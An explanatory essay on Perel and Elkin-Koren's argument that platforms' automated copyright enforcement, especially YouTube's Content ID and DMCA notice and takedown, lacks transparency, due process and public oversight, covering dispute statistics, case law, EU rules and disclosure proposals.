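# Niva Elkin-Koren and Maayan Perel on accountability in algorithmic copyright enforcement

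## How copyright enforcement on platforms became automated

Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren, two Israeli legal scholars, published "Accountability in Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement" in the *Stanford Technology Law Review* in 2016. They argue that online platforms use software to enforce copyright but are barely accountable for the results. Perel earned a doctorate in law at the University of Pennsylvania in 2014, practised intellectual property law in New York until 2016 and later joined the law faculty of Netanya Academic College. According to her CV, Elkin-Koren wrote a Stanford dissertation on copyright and cyberspace in the 1990s, founded the Haifa Center for Law and Technology in 2003 and was a professor at Haifa when the article came out. She moved to Tel Aviv University in 2020.

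The article is about "online intermediaries", more commonly called platforms, which are services such as YouTube that host or distribute what their users post. Users post a lot of material that belongs to other people, and under US law the platform can sometimes be liable along with the uploader. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), describes two doctrines that courts have developed for this. Contributory infringement covers someone who intentionally induces or encourages another person's infringement. Vicarious liability covers someone who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, such as the owner of a hall where a band plays unlicensed songs. A rights holder who wins can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the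 infringement was wilful, so a site with millions of uploads risks very large damages.

### Notice and takedown

Congress addressed the problem in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), although the article's abstract dates the resulting regime to the early 1990s. Section 512 of the Act created four safe harbours, which protect online services that meet certain conditions from paying for their users' infringements. The safe harbour for hosting matters most here. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), the platform must have a policy for terminating repeat infringers, act quickly once it knows of specific infringing material, not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control, and respond to notices from rights holders.

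1. The rights holder sends the platform a signed notice. It identifies the copyrighted work and the location of the material, gives contact details, and states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use. The sender also states that the notice is accurate, but swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority to act for the owner.
2. The platform removes the material "expeditiously". No court has looked at the claim, and the platform need not judge it.
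3. The platform tells the uploader, who can send a counter-notice. In it the uploader swears to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, gives a name and address, and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court.
4. The platform passes the counter-notice on and restores the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the rights holder has gone to court in the meantime.

Following this procedure is optional. A platform that ignores it loses the safe harbour, but a rights holder who sues must still prove that the platform is liable. Section 512 also states that the safe harbour does not depend on a platform monitoring its service or looking for infringements.

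### Two kinds of automation

For about a decade people did most of this work, and many services received dozens or hundreds of complaints a year. Then rights holders turned to software that finds suspected copies and sends notices in bulk. Google's search engine, which has a safe harbour on similar terms, received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the Robo Notice*. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search processed more than five billion requests in 2025, many of them for pages that Google had never indexed.

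Small legal teams could not read notices arriving at that rate. Some companies removed everything that rights holders reported, since ignoring a valid notice could be very expensive. Others wrote software to sort the notices and had a person review only the riskiest, usually those that individuals had written themselves. Still others went beyond the statute and adopted what *The Rise of the Robo Notice* calls "DMCA+" measures: special takedown privileges for trusted senders, changes to search results, and filters that check uploads before anyone complains.

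Perel and Elkin-Koren use the term algorithmic enforcement for both bulk notices and platform software. This is reasonable from the uploader's side, because the video disappears either way, but the two are quite different legally. *Challenging The Black Box*, a description of their project, can blur this difference because it gives notice and takedown as its example of platforms that monitor and filter as well as remove. The DMCA governs a notice whether a lawyer or a program sends it. A filter acts without a notice, so the uploader has no statutory right to a counter-notice, and what happens next depends largely on the platform's policy and its agreements with rights holders. Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, calls these agreements "DMCA-plus agreements".

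### How Content ID works

The best-known filter is YouTube's Content ID, which dates from 2007. According to a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (2026), it consists of a database of reference files and a program that scans every upload for matches. A rights holder supplies a recording or a film, states what rights it owns and in which countries, and chooses in advance whether to block matching videos, monetise them (take the advertising revenue) or only track their audience. YouTube's software reduces the reference file to a "fingerprint", a compact digital description of its sound or picture, and compares new uploads with it.

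For music, the software first looks for the same recording. If it finds none, it compares melodies, so it can detect cover versions. One video can receive several claims at once, for example from a record label that owns the recording and a publisher that owns the song.

The matching has to recognize some altered copies, because uploaders try to evade it by mirroring the picture, shifting the pitch or putting a frame around the image. But YouTube acknowledges that looser matching would begin to flag works that are only similar.

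YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which cites YouTube's newest copyright transparency report. That is 14% more than in 2024 and roughly 79 claims every second. YouTube restricts access to Content ID, and only 4,454 rights holders made these claims, while 295,531 used its ordinary web form to request removals.

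Content ID accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube that year. Software alone handled a slightly smaller share, because some rights holders can also search for videos and claim them by hand. These manual claims are rare. YouTube counted 99.63% of Content ID claims as automatic in the second half of 2023, and TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* again put the share above 99%.

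### A film review with a twelve-second clip

Suppose a critic posts a one-minute review of a two-hour film and includes a 12-second clip without a licence. Whether the clip infringes depends on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists criticism and comment among the typical purposes, and courts weigh four factors case by case: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount and importance of what the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. The third factor compares the clip with the film, so the critic took only about 0.17% of the original, even though the clip fills a fifth of the review. The critic has a good but not certain argument for fair use, and it might be weaker if the clip gave away the ending.

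Before the review existed, the studio supplied the film as a reference file and chose to block matches. Content ID finds the 12 seconds and blocks the video without anyone having watched it. The software can measure how much footage matches, which bears on one of the four fair use factors, but a fingerprint doesn't indicate whether the critic is analyzing the scene or just showing it. In *Algorithmic Fair Use*, Burk argues more generally that automating this kind of legal standard raises practical as well as technical problems, and that the software's limits will come to shape what users expect of the law.

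(The critic's camera angle can matter more than the critic's argument. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, vertical videos of one to three minutes count as Shorts, and an active claim blocks a Short of that length whatever policy the rights holder chose. A studio that wanted only the advertising money would still block the review.)

The critic now files a dispute and explains why the clip is fair use. This is the first time a person can weigh the doctrine, but the studio decides. It has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim, which lapses if the studio does nothing. If the studio reinstates the claim and the critic appeals, the studio then has seven days to send a formal takedown request, which it must do to keep the video down.

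Section 512 applies only at this point. In its takedown request, the studio must state a good-faith belief that the law does not permit the use. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a sender must consider fair use before making that statement, but an honest, mistaken belief is enough. YouTube can refuse the request, but it then risks losing its safe harbour for that video. If it accepts, it removes the review and gives the channel a copyright strike. A Content ID claim alone usually doesn't harm the channel, so the critic risks more by disputing the claim this far than by accepting it at the start.

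The critic can still send a counter-notice. YouTube will then restore the review unless the studio sues, in which case a judge can rule on fair use. Until then, every decision to keep the review offline has come from the studio, from software applying the studio's instructions, or from a platform concerned about its own liability.

### Why platforms filter more than the law requires

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007 out of fear of lawsuits. The media company Viacom had sued it for $1 billion that year, and music labels were threatening to follow. That fear explains less of why YouTube kept filtering and the system grew, because courts went on to interpret the safe harbour in the platforms' favour. As Ochoa recounts, they held in the Viacom case and others that a platform is obliged to act only when it knows of specific infringing material.

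Bargaining power partly explains why platforms automated copyright enforcement. *The Rise of the Robo Notice* describes smaller services that let rights holders remove material directly from their systems, and larger ones that adopted filters partly to keep some control over what stayed up. The expense of filters also gave an advantage to companies that could afford them, since a new competitor would have to build or buy one too.

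Money is probably the stronger reason now. Rights holders chose to monetise more than 90% of Content ID claims in 2025, and by the end of 2024 the system had paid them over $12 billion. Grosse Ruse-Khan, in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, describes this as a move from blocking to monetisation. Unlicensed uploads that once led to legal disputes now earn rights holders money, and YouTube keeps the videos. European law adds pressure too. Arnórsson and colleagues list state-of-the-art filtering among the things YouTube must do to avoid liability there.

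The US Supreme Court weakened the legal reason for enforcing copyright in March 2026. In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet access provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices of illegal downloading. The Court unanimously threw out the verdict. It held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the rule too narrow, and warned that access providers now have little reason to comply with the DMCA. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make suits against platforms harder as well.

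The change is smaller than it looks for a platform like YouTube, because the Court did not rule on vicarious liability. Cox had escaped that claim in the lower court because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did online. A platform that sells advertising against individual videos would find it harder to make that argument. A hosting company has already tried to use the ruling and failed, as Van der Sar reported in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*. The judge found that vicarious liability still supported the award. The decision is a weak precedent, since the company had never appeared to defend the original case and the judge had other grounds for refusing to reopen it.

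The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most service providers to keep following the DMCA as an extra layer of protection. That seems right for notice and takedown. Filtering depended less on the statute, and *Cox* does not change the advertising revenue or the agreements with rights holders. The ruling may strengthen platforms' position when they next negotiate those agreements, but YouTube's 2025 figures predate it and cannot reflect any such effect.

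## The argument that private enforcement escapes accountability

Perel and Elkin-Koren define accountability as the extent to which decision makers must justify their choices, answer for their actions and bear responsibility for their failures. They analyse it through three factors: transparency, due process and public oversight. Transparency means that information is available about what a platform removes, by what criteria and who decides. Due process means fair procedure for the person affected, including notice, reasons, review and a chance to object. Public oversight means that people outside the platform can check and correct how it enforces the law.

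A platform could do well on one of these and badly on the others. It could publish every rule its software applies but offer no appeal. Or it could give each uploader a careful private hearing but publish nothing, so nobody else would notice if it kept removing the same kind of lawful video.

The film critic with the 12-second clip gets a little transparency, due process and public oversight. YouTube tells the critic that a studio has claimed the review, but not how long a clip must be before the software matches it, or what the studio's agreement with YouTube says. The critic can object, but the review is already offline, and the first person to read the objection works for the studio. Public oversight is weakest, because people who might have watched the review don't know it exists.

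The article's argument has five main premises:

1. Platforms now both enforce copyright and adjudicate disputes about it.
2. They are profit-maximising companies and may be biased.
3. Their decisions shape people's access to lawful speech.
4. The checks that bind courts and government agencies do not bind them.
5. Counter-notices do not fill the gap.

### Who makes the decision

The claim that platforms adjudicate is only partly right, since they don't have to judge a takedown notice and they let the claimant decide the first Content ID dispute. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, a dispute counts as resolved for the claimant if the claimant upholds its own claim, which from the critic's point of view is worse than having a biased judge decide it.

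In *Privatizing Copyright*, Tang argues that platforms and rights holders also write the rules. Scholars, including Perel and Elkin-Koren, have concentrated on section 512, but confidential licences govern most copyrighted material in users' posts on the largest platforms. Tang's main evidence is a leaked 2018 contract between Facebook and independent music publishers. It let a publisher have users' videos blocked if a songwriter had a "bona fide" objection, and it did not mention fair use. Congress had deliberately limited this kind of personal veto to works of visual art. The contract also barred publishers from revealing that it existed.

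Tang gives the example of a film that used John Lennon's "Imagine" to criticise the song's message. A federal court found that this was fair use and refused to stop the film's release. If the film had appeared only on Facebook, a clause like the one in the contract would have let Lennon's heirs take it down anyway.

One contract with smaller publishers is weak evidence about the industry. Tang thinks the major music companies have almost certainly obtained terms at least as generous, because they insist on clauses guaranteeing this. But the claim that the largest platforms no longer rely on section 512 is overstated for YouTube, where many rights holders still use the takedown form. Where licences replace the statute, they make the accountability problem worse than the article's focus on section 512 suggests, because anyone can read a statute and lobby to change it.

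### Profit and bias

A platform risks large damages if it ignores a valid notice, but usually only an annoyed user if it removes a lawful video. It therefore has a reason to favour rights holders even if none of its staff are prejudiced against critics. *Challenging The Black Box* adds that companies could abuse unaccountable enforcement to keep out competitors.

But YouTube also has financial reasons to restrain claimants, since a blocked video earns nothing and false claims drive away video creators. This is partly why it limits access to Content ID. TorrentFreak describes a news channel that uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover and ended up making claims against other channels that used it, including NASA's own.

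Most claims just redirect the advertising money. This matters little to critics who only want an audience, but those who live on advertising lose the income from a lawful review to the studio that made the film.

### Why a match does not settle fair use

Burk, in *Algorithmic Fair Use*, starts from the distinction between rules and standards. A rule states in advance what people may do, while a standard leaves a judge to weigh the circumstances afterwards. Software can apply some rules. For example, US law lets a non-profit agricultural body perform certain music at its annual fair, and a program could check the event's location and advertising.

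Fair use is a standard, and the system's designers must make choices about each factor. To estimate how the critic's clip affects the market for the film, they need a model of that market and data to put in it. Counting the seconds is easy, but they must also decide how much the clip's length matters, because even a short excerpt can weigh against fair use if it contains the "heart" of the work.

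A machine-learning system could instead look for patterns in past judgments, which are fairly predictable. Burk replies that finding a resemblance to earlier cases is not the same as making a legal decision, and that courts keep changing the doctrine. Updating the system wouldn't fully solve this, since updates also bring unexpected changes.

Writing in 2019, Burk thought the prospects for a "judge on a chip" were remote at best. Current AI models can follow the argument of a film review and discuss the four fair use factors in detail, so the technical part of the objection is much weaker now. The objection about authority still holds, because engineers would be making policy choices that otherwise fall to legislators and judges, without answering to the public.

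The duty to consider fair use before sending a takedown notice comes from *Lenz v. Universal*. Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her baby dancing while Prince's "Let's Go Crazy" played in the background. Universal had it removed, and Lenz sued. The appeals court held that a sender who merely "pays lip service" to considering fair use can be liable. But a sender who makes an honest mistake is protected, so an uploader needs evidence of what the sender believed and will rarely have it.

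The judges had originally gone further. Their 2015 opinion described computer algorithms as an apparently valid, good-faith way to process large numbers of notices while still considering fair use. They removed that passage in 2016, so *Lenz* doesn't settle whether software can do the considering. (Universal had found and assessed the video by hand.)

### How often enforcement goes wrong

The best-known error figures come from Urban, Karaganis and Schofield's *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They drew a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from a public archive of more than 108 million, most of them automated requests to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sample, the material plainly did not match the work that the sender said it infringed. The same rate across the archive would mean about 4.5 million such requests. The researchers also found that 28.4% of the sampled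 requests had features that raised questions about their validity, such as a possible fair use defence.

The 4.2% figure is more reliable, because a questionable request may still be correct and no court ruled on these requests. Neither figure is an error rate for Content ID. Content ID matches the recording itself, whereas many of the bots that generated these notices searched for titles and other text.

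Israel adopted fair use in 2007, and Elkin-Koren (2016), in *The New Frontiers Of User Rights*, examined how its courts and platforms handled copyright enforcement afterwards. She concluded that a fair use provision alone cannot protect access to knowledge and that platforms should build fair use into their enforcement systems. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren later studied takedown requests in *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement* (2018). According to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), they point out that rights holders usually target global platforms rather than local ones. If so, a few large companies decide much of how a country's fair use law applies in practice.

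In *Playing with Machines* (2020), Gray and Suzor trained a language model to sort 76.7 million YouTube videos into categories in which takedowns had been controversial, then compared removals by Content ID with removals under the DMCA. This comparison can show which kinds of video are removed most often, but not how many removals were mistakes, because a high removal rate for full-length films, for example, would be a sign that the system was working.

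According to more recent YouTube figures reported by TorrentFreak, uploaders disputed 12,840,608 Content ID claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67.42% of the disputes. That comes to about 8.7 million successful disputes, or one for every 290 claims. Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time.

Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers the second half of 2023, attributes these victories to claimants who released the claim or didn't respond in time, so they are not findings by a neutral judge. A studio might let a valid claim lapse because the video isn't worth the trouble, and rejecting a dispute doesn't prove that the video infringes.

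The low dispute rate is even harder to interpret. Suppose that every successful dispute involved a wrongful claim. Then:

successful disputes = claims × error rate × share of wronged uploaders who dispute and win

YouTube publishes enough to work out the first two quantities, but not the last two. The 8.7 million successful disputes would mean that about 86% of wronged uploaders disputed and won if 0.4% of claims were wrong, but only about 7% if 5% were wrong. The same total could therefore come from a very accurate system or from one in which most wronged uploaders give up.

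Uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's web form, nearly 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. The form probably attracts worse claims, since YouTube's reviewers suspected a false assertion of ownership in more than 6% of requests. But people also have more reason to object when their video is removed and their channel gets a strike than when they lose a little advertising money. EFF, a digital rights group, rejects YouTube's optimistic reading of the figures, arguing that users lack the time and money to press for improvements and have no comparable service to move to.

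Automation itself may not be the main source of error. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims and 0.54% of automated ones. The comparison is imperfect because people may be handling harder cases that the software missed.

### What an uploader can do about it

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process restrains the government, not private companies. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Prager University v. Google* (2020) that YouTube does not become part of the state by hosting public debate. Federal law requires government agencies to explain many of their decisions and lets people challenge them in court, but these requirements do not apply to a platform's decision to remove a video.

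Perel and Elkin-Koren, as Tang quotes them, compare removal before a hearing to "an extra-judicial temporary restraining order", a phrase they take from earlier work by Urban and Quilter. Real orders of this kind have safeguards. A federal judge who grants one without hearing the other side needs specific facts showing immediate and irreparable harm, and the order normally expires within 14 days. The judge also usually requires the applicant to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrongful. A rights holder who sends a takedown notice, by contrast, needs a good-faith belief and puts up no money.

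A counter-notice is formally quite powerful, since the platform restores the material unless the rights holder sues. In 2025, 10,698 Content ID claims reached the stage where the claimant had to go to court, and fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit. Uploaders who persisted this far therefore almost always got their videos back. But very few persisted, and judges could have considered at most about 100 of 2.5 billion claims.

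Urban, Karaganis and Schofield also found that users rarely sent counter-notices. Burk's explanation is that a program can send another notice almost for free, while an uploader must spend time on a legal dispute and perhaps pay a lawyer. Delay also harms uploaders, because a film review restored three weeks after the film opens has missed most of its audience. Only the uploader can object, although takedowns also harm viewers. Perel and Elkin-Koren argue that the number of takedowns makes it "impossible for the public as a whole" to spot and contest wrongful ones promptly.

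Sometimes the platform rejects the counter-notice. In October 2026 the musician Samantha Shokin found that YouTube had removed her recording of a public-domain Bulgarian folk song. Gault (2026) reports in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* that a company founded the year before had claimed her five-year-old recording. YouTube rejected two counter-notices because it was unclear whether she had a valid reason for sending them, and told her to contact the company, which ignored her.

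The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from Gault's publication, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). It explained that the video had received no views, though it had received 125,000. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but Shokin had already used the procedure Congress provided, and it took a reporter to get the video back. A platform that refuses a valid counter-notice loses its statutory protection against a suit by the uploader, but its terms of service usually leave the uploader little to sue for.

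### The case against more process

Many rights holders think the law already protects uploaders and platforms too much. The US Copyright Office largely agreed in its 2020 report, *Section 512 of Title 17*, concluding that the balance Congress intended had been "tilted askew" against rights holders. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) partly blames federal courts' interpretation of the statute, and says that piracy grew exponentially while platforms' legal risk fell.

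The strongest version of this complaint is itself about accountability, because counting only wrongful removals would leave out what a platform wrongly left up. A musician without access to Content ID has to search for copies, report each one and start again when someone reposts it. If the platform reacts slowly, she may have no practical remedy either. In *The Promises of Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement*, Husovec (2018) quotes a campaign that wanted a single notice to keep a work off a site permanently.

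This doesn't refute Perel and Elkin-Koren, because a system can fail both Shokin and a songwriter whose work is on hundreds of pirate pages. But it makes reform harder, since a longer hearing before removal would give pirates more time. Sag sees no easy way to measure the harm from infringement, or to weigh the lawful speech that the safe harbours make possible against the lawful speech that wrongful takedowns suppress.

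Douek makes a different objection in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She argues that lawyers wrongly picture content moderation as a series of small court cases and expect more notice, reasons and appeals to produce better results. The most important decisions come earlier, when a company designs its software, sets thresholds and chooses which errors to tolerate. Appeals correct mistakes one at a time, and only for the people who complain. She wants regulators to concentrate on how platforms design and check the whole system.

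The number of claims supports Douek's objection. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 2025's Content ID claims, YouTube would need more than 200,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the disputed claims would take about 1,100, which a company of Google's size could afford, although more people would dispute claims if disputing were easier. Scale is therefore a good reason not to require a hearing before every block, but a poor reason to let the claimant decide the first dispute. Douek's objection also applies mainly to due process, and she recommends something close to public oversight, the article's third factor.

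### What European law requires

The European Union has tried to require both filtering and protection for uploaders. Article 17 of its 2019 Copyright Directive makes large sharing platforms liable for unlicensed uploads unless they make "best efforts" to obtain licences and to block works that rights holders have identified. They must also remove infringing material when notified and try to prevent it from being uploaded again. In practice, platforms usually do this with automated filters.

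The same article prohibits these measures from blocking lawful uploads and specifically protects quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Rights holders must justify their requests to block material. Users must have access to a fast complaint procedure with human review and a way to settle disputes out of court. Poland challenged the filtering provisions, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld them in 2022, partly because of these protections. The court held that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

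Germany turned this into a rule that software can apply. Its 2021 law presumes that some uploads are lawful if they use less than half of a work and combine that part with other material. The presumption covers film clips of up to 15 seconds that earn the uploader little or nothing, and longer extracts if the uploader marks them as lawful. The platform must normally leave such a video up while it handles a complaint. The critic's 12-second clip would probably stay online in Germany during the dispute, whereas under Content ID in the US it would stay offline.

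The Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, adds duties that are not limited to copyright:

| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 17 | Give the user specific reasons for a restriction, including the legal or contractual ground and whether it used automation |
| 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months and not decide them by software alone |
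| 21 | Engage with an independent, certified dispute body if the user chooses one |

Small companies are generally exempt from all but the first of these duties. The dispute bodies cannot impose a binding decision, so the review could stay offline even if the critic wins. The critic could also go to court.

Recent assessments suggest that these rights have not yet solved the problem. Frosio, in *Algorithmic Enclosure*, finds that filters still block lawful uses that depend on context and that users face opaque decisions and weak remedies. *Great Disappearance Acts* also reports that filters often fail to account for copyright exceptions. Frosio blames the lack of human-centred safeguards around automation and does not conclude that platforms should stop using it.

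## Whether disclosure would make the systems accountable

Perel and Elkin-Koren complain that the public doesn't know which uploads trigger enforcement software, how platforms reach their decisions or who makes them. Their 2016 article explores making platforms disclose more as a remedy, but a year later they doubted that disclosure could make the systems accountable.

### Why outsiders struggle to inspect the software

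Perel and Elkin-Koren explain their doubts about disclosure in a follow-up essay, *Black Box Tinkering* (2017). Its abstract, reproduced in Copyright Evidence's *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*, describes decision criteria concealed behind "a veil of code" that people cannot easily read. The software also changes as it learns from new data, so an accurate description can go out of date even if nobody decides to change the rules. Content ID's results would change even if the software learned nothing, because rights holders keep adding reference files. The same film review could pass one day and match the next, once the studio had supplied the film.

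The last obstacle, the amount of information, is the weakest of the three. Nobody could review billions of Content ID claims a year, but researchers could get a fair estimate of the error rate from a few thousand randomly chosen claims if outsiders could see the videos and what they matched.

### What YouTube could disclose about the film review

The source code would show how the software turns a film into a fingerprint and compares it with the critic's video, but not the studio's instructions or its contract with YouTube. If part of the system learned its rule from data, the code would reveal even less. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that such code contains the learning method and not the resulting rule. Yoo (2024) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that even publishing the variables and their weights is not enough without information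 about the training data.

The decision criteria would be more useful to the critic. They would include the shortest clip that counts as a match and when, if ever, a person checks a block. The critic could then shorten the clip before uploading. The public could also see whether any criterion allowed for criticism, a policy choice that people can debate without reading code.

A record of the outcome would identify the claimant and include the length of the match, the action taken and the result of any dispute. The critic already knows most of this. Researchers could use thousands of such records to check whether the studio blocked hostile reviews more often than friendly ones, but only if they could link each record to its video.

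### Trade secrets and *Viacom v. YouTube*

In *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube Inc* (2008), a $1 billion lawsuit, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York refused to give Viacom the source code of two programs. One ran Google's and YouTube's search functions and had taken more than a thousand person-years of work. Viacom suspected that YouTube had designed its search tool to make infringing videos easier to find, but had no evidence of this. The judge would not endanger such a valuable secret "merely to allay speculation".

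The other program was Video ID, later called Content ID. YouTube's engineers had spent about 50,000 hours on it. Viacom wanted to show that YouTube could do more to control infringement. The judge replied that Viacom could learn how the program worked "from use and observation of its operation" and from patent applications and technical papers.

The same order gave Viacom much information about outcomes. YouTube had to hand over copies of all the millions of videos it had removed and a 12-terabyte log of who had watched what. The log included users' login names and internet addresses, but the judge dismissed YouTube's privacy concerns as speculative.

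So trade secrecy protected the code much better than it protected the records. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks outcomes matter more than code. But Viacom got the records only because it was suing, and it wanted YouTube to filter more. A critic who has had one review blocked is unlikely to get far enough in a lawsuit to demand similar records.

### Whether disclosure helps infringers

YouTube also argued in *Viacom* that publishing the code would teach infringers how to trick Video ID, and the judge accepted this. The risk is real, but it depends on what the platform discloses. If YouTube announced that it ignored matches shorter than ten seconds, this would be very useful to critics who quote short clips but of little use to someone who wants to post a whole film. Publishing exactly how far an uploader must shift the pitch to avoid a match would mostly help pirates.

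Secrecy hasn't stopped people from evading copyright filters. An EFF paper excerpted by Digital Scholarship describes hundreds of YouTube videos about avoiding Content ID. Their advice is to keep clips short, add a coloured border or put the footage in a corner of the screen. Uploaders who follow it learn the filter's limits, which have little to do with fair use.

Platforms also have less admirable reasons to prefer secrecy, since it hides their mistakes and their concessions to rights holders. A regulator could reasonably ask a platform to show how a particular disclosure would help infringers. If the risk proved real, the platform could give the information to an auditor in confidence instead of publishing it.

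### Proving that a platform followed its own rules

Kroll and colleagues object to the idea that openness produces accountability. They argue that seeing the code is often unnecessary, because computer scientists have other ways to show that a system behaves properly, and that it is also insufficient, because even experts often can't tell from code what a program will do. A person who knows the published rule may still wonder whether the system applied it.

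They propose designing systems to prove what they call procedural regularity, meaning that the operator announced a set of rules and applied them consistently. Their tools come from cryptography. Applied to Content ID, they might work like this:

1. YouTube publishes a "commitment" to its matching rule. This is a string of characters that acts like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule from it, but YouTube can't secretly substitute another rule later.
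2. When the software blocks the review, YouTube produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that the committed rule really does lead to a block for this video, and it doesn't reveal the rule.
3. The critic, or more likely an expert acting for the critic, checks the proof against the commitment.

This would answer a critic who suspected that YouTube had singled out the review, but not one who thought the rule itself was bad, since a platform can apply a bad rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters a lot here because the main complaint about Content ID is that it consistently ignores fair use. They also say that these methods work best when engineers build them in from the start, and Content ID is nearly twenty years old.

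### Voluntary reports, archives and guidance

*Challenging The Black Box* mentions Google's Transparency Report as an example of market-driven disclosure that the law does not require. When the article came out, that report covered Google's search engine but gave no count of Content ID claims. YouTube released its first copyright report only in December 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*.

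These reports have made trends visible. According to EFF's reading of the first one, Content ID generated 772 million claims in six months, and uploaders won 60% of disputes. By 2025 they were winning about two-thirds. The dispute rate for automated claims rose from 0.42% in the second half of 2023, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, to 0.54% in 2024. Readers can't tell from the published totals whether the software became less accurate or more people learned how to object.

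Google also reports that YouTube's software blocked more than 4 million video uploads in the second half of 2023 because they appeared to be copies of previously removed videos. The public never saw these uploads, so outsiders can't check whether they were copies.

Some companies have published voluntary reports for years. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com and Tumblr, published its 25th half-yearly report in February 2026. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says that people continue to exploit notice and takedown, and that bad actors increasingly use AI to abuse it and the EU's equivalent rules. Such reports are useful because they describe how abuse works, but each company decides what to count and can stop reporting at any time.

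Lumen, formerly called Chilling Effects, is a public archive of takedown notices that companies choose to share. Readers can compare the work named in each notice with the material it targets, as Urban, Karaganis and Schofield did in their study of takedown errors. But the archive can't include actions a filter takes without a notice, such as Content ID claims.

The archive has also become harder to search. R Street's *Tools for transparency in copyright law* reports that the archive removed its individual notice pages from search engine results. Its staff cited the number of notices and the strong concerns of the people who sent them, and called the removal an interim step while they worked out how to balance those concerns against public education.

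Another approach is to explain the law to users without changing the platform. *Challenging The Black Box* gives "the FCC's Fair Use Principles" as its example. This is probably a mistaken reference to the principles for user-made video that EFF and other groups published in 2007, since the FCC regulates communications, not copyright. Those principles also addressed platforms, recommending automatic blocking only if the picture and sound both matched the same work and that work made up nearly all of the upload, for example 90%. The film clip fills a fifth of the critic's review, so the review would have stayed up.

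YouTube's software does not follow that recommendation. Because the filter doesn't apply the law, creators can't get a video past it by knowing the law. They have instead developed their own theories about how the systems work, which *Busting copyright gossip* (2025) calls "copyright gossip".

### Free speech limits on compelled reporting in the US

Section 512 doesn't require platforms to publish figures about removals. Congress could require this, but platforms would probably challenge the requirement under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech.

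The leading case is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which concerned a California law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because they made companies express views on controversial subjects in categories the state had chosen. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them. Keller (2025), in *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech*, notes that challenges to reporting laws in California and New York had succeeded in lower courts.

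A law that required YouTube to report the number of copyright claims it handles would probably be easier to defend. The number of videos that a studio blocked is a fact, and YouTube can report it without taking a side in a political dispute. Requiring YouTube to explain whether each blocked video was fair use would be riskier, because it would compel an opinion and cost far more at YouTube's scale.

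### What mandatory disclosure has produced in Europe

The EU requires much more disclosure. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms, except small ones, must send the reasons for each moderation decision to the user and to a public database. According to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, 367 platforms submitted about 3.8 billion statements of reasons in the latest six-month period, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated.

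Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* found that YouTube submitted more than 946,000 decisions in the database's intellectual property category in the 30 days before 27 July 2024, more than any other very large platform. Content ID generated over 180 million claims worldwide in an average month that year. The two figures may be compatible, since the first covers only the EU and most claims leave the video online, but outsiders can't reconcile them from the published totals.

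The blog post also summarises a study that suggests YouTube understates copyright removals. Researchers checked 83,676 videos from German and French channels in 2022 to see which had disappeared. YouTube attributed many of the removals to unknown reasons or a deleted account. By also counting those in categories such as film and music as copyright removals, the researchers estimated that copyright accounted for the loss of up to 2.17% of the sample. This is an informed guess, because a music video can disappear for other reasons. The study also concerns the messages YouTube shows in place of missing videos, and these predate the EU database.

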